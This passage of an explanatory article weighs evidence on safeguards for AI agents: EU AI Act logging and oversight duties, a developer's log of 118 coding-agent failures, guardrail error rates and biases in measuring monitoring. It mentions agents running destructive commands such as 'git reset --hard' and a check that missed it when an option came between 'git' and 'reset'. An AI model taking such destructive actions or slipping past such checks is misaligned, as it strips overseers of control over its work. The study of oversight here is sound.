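Some companies will add traces and approval steps because the law requires logs and human oversight, whether or not these reduce failures. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output or stopping them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the shop's refund agent would probably not be covered. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Switching on a feature doesn't by itself meet either duty. A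 hiring agent's trace may omit the events needed to investigate a risk, and an approval button achieves little if the reviewer lacks the information or authority to refuse. Article 14 also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so a company whose reviewer approves everything by reflex would struggle to claim effective oversight.

### Comparisons of failures in deployed agents

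As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made a randomized or matched comparison of failures in deployed agents with and without a particular safeguard. Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions from real work, but users chose their own approval mode.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's log of 118 failures involving coding agents, comes closest to a before-and-after record. The developer added rules and automatic checks over time and recorded whether the same kind of failure happened again. Failures in the largest category, labelled "drift", kept happening after the developer added new checks.

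Some of the fixes were faulty. One check meant to catch `git reset --hard`, a command that discards unsaved changes to code, missed it when an option came between `git` and `reset`. A false alarm from another check came back weeks later. The log also lists failures that the fixes caused, including one involving a timer meant to stop agents from editing out-of-date files.

The log is useful because it includes fixes that didn't work, which vendors rarely publish. But "not recurred" in the log can mean as little as seven days without the failure. A failure that happens at random about once a month has a 79% chance of not happening in a given week, even if the fix does nothing. It is also hard to decide which failures are of the same kind. When the failures in the log were categorized twice, only 72.6% got the same category both times.

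*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a guardrail in production wrongly blocked less than 1% of the time and wrongly allowed less than 2%. These figures come from the guardrail's developers and measure its accuracy, not its effect on the agents' failures.

Adoption figures can't replace such a comparison. A company can report that it has tracing even if nobody reads the traces. Companies may also add safeguards because their agents have already failed or because the agents handle money, which would make companies with safeguards look worse than those without them.

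Better monitoring can make a successful change look like a failure. Suppose a shop's agent issues 50 wrong refunds a month and customers report ten of them. The shop then adds tracing, which detects 80% of wrong refunds, and uses the traces to reduce them to 30 a month. It now counts 24 wrong refunds a month instead of ten, although the true number has fallen by 40%.

Customer testimonials are biased toward success because vendors choose whom to quote. If a guardrail has no effect and failures vary randomly from month to month, roughly half of its customers will have fewer failures in the month after they switch it on. A vendor with 200 customers could easily find ten with impressive improvements. Customers who saw no benefit may have stopped using the product and are unlikely to appear in an announcement.

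Some companies may already have better evidence in their records. Teams in the study by Pan and colleagues use A/B tests. A test that randomly assigned requests to versions with and without a guardrail would provide the missing comparison, but a company may not want to send customers to a version with fewer safeguards or to publish the result.
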